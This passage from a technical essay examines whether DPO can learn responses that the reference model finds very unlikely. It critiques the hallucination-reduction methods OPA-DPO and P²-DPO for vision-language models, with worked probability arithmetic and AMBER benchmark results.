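Some researchers make a stronger claim, that DPO can't learn a response at all if the reference model assigns it almost no probability. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue this for models that describe images. These models often hallucinate, mentioning things that aren't in the picture. Many training examples pair the model's own description with a corrected one that it was unlikely to write.

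One argument is that the KL divergence goes to infinity as the reference model's probability of a response approaches zero, if the trained model still gives that response. But the divergence grows only logarithmically, so raising a response's probability from $10^{-50}$ to 1% adds just $0.01 \times \ln 10^{48} \approx 1.1$, a penalty of 0.11 reward points at $\beta = 0.1$.

The obstacle is the size of the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of one point multiplies a response's relative probability by 22,000, which would raise this response's probability to only about $10^{-46}$. It would need a lead of 11.5 points to become as likely as all the others together. At $\beta = 0.01$, 1.15 points would be enough.

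Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different version in *P²-DPO*, in which the gradient vanishes. They argue that DPO's implicit reward for a response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, becomes infinite as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ approaches zero, which reduces the pair's weight in the gradient to zero. However, $\pi_\theta$ starts out equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so this pair begins with a weight of one half, like any other.

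Yang and colleagues start from a weight of one half but claim it collapses after a single update. Reducing it to 0.09 at $\beta = 0.1$ would require the log-probability to rise by 23, a large change for one update.

A sounder version of the argument is that the weight can fall close to zero before the response becomes likely enough to be sampled. Suppose the model's typical answers to a short question have probabilities around $10^{-10}$, while the chosen answer starts at $10^{-50}$. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, the weight changes as follows.

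| Probability of the chosen answer | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-50}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $10^{-40}$ | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.0001 | 0.28 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, raising the chosen answer's probability to $10^{-40}$ adds 2.3 to its implicit reward and removes most of the pair's initial weight, but the model will still never give that answer. At $\beta = 0.01$, the pair keeps more than half of its initial weight even when the probability reaches $10^{-10}$. Sun and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, which may have helped Zephyr learn from UltraFeedback.

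A response can have a tiny probability without being unusual for the model. With an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, an ordinary response of 240 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. The average log-probability per token is a better measure of how unusual a response is. A model also doesn't have to reproduce a response exactly to learn from it, because an update can make similar responses more likely. Without this effect, Zephyr's large gain from training on other models' answers would be hard to explain.

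### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the corrected responses more likely before DPO begins. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, corrects the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the corrections and on reference answers, and DPO starts from the fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended a similar first step for datasets generated by a model that is unavailable.

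The table gives hallucination rates on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images, for two sizes of the image-language model LLaVA-1.5. Lower is better.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Combining fine-tuning with DPO works best, but the smaller model's results don't show that fine-tuning allowed DPO to work. Fine-tuning alone lowered the rate by 11.5 points and DPO alone by 12.1, and together they lowered it by 23.1, almost exactly the sum of the two. For the larger model, the combined drop was 19.0 points, more than the 14.7-point sum of the separate drops, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

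They also report that plain DPO barely changed the probabilities of 200 heavily corrected responses. In the smaller model, it moved the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.039. After the fine-tuning step, DPO moved them even less, by 0.025, although the corrected responses were by then much more likely. The fine-tuning itself moved them by 0.276, with a peak learning rate 20 times higher than DPO's. DPO's small effect may therefore come largely from its low learning rate.

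### Implicit preference strength

P²-DPO uses only responses written by the model being trained. The model writes a chosen description using an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image, and a rejected one after that part has been partly erased. A second set of pairs contrasts descriptions of clean and noisy images.

Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with human-corrected ones using implicit preference strength, a measure of how well the pairs agree with the starting model's probabilities. They don't give a formula, but they treat a large negative value as a sign that DPO will have difficulty learning from a pair. The measure could be an easily computed alternative to the boundary score, since it needs no judge.

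The next table sets the measure beside AMBER hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which started at 36.4.

| Training pairs | Average strength | Share of pairs below zero | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | −58.52 | 68.3% | 34.5 |
| Cropped and erased images only | 12.35 | 8.5% | 33.6 |
| Clean and noisy images only | 45.58 | 44.2% | 34.7 |

The three rates are nearly the same, so the measure didn't predict which pairs would reduce hallucinations most. The model's own pairs did better than human corrections on two other benchmarks and slightly worse on a third. The full method, which uses both kinds of pair and an extra loss term, lowered the AMBER rate to 26.7 in the main results and 29.3 in the ablation runs.

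A negative value is not a good reason to discard a pair either. It probably means that the model assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, which is what DPO is meant to correct.

OPA-DPO reduced hallucinations much more than P²-DPO did, with about as much data (4,800 examples against 5,446 pairs). The two methods differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and OPA-DPO made the model's descriptions less complete, lowering the share of objects mentioned from 51.6% to 47.9%. Still, its results show that responses a model would rarely write can be very useful, at least when supervised fine-tuning first makes them more likely.
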